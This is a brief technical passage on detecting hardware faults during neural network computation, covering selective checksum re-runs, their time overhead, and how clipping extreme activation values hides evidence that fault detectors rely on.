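A system can also use the detector to choose which inputs get a slower check. If running every input with checksums adds 14% to the running time, repeating only the flagged inputs with checksums on adds about 5.7% at a 5% false alarm rate. The checksums in the repeated run can also reveal a defective arithmetic unit that is still producing errors.

Activation limits that set extreme values to zero remove the evidence that many detectors rely on, so the system should record any value outside the limits before replacing it and pass that record to the detector as an extra signal. The builder also has to repeat the fault injection with the limits in place, because the faults that still change an answer will mostly be mild.
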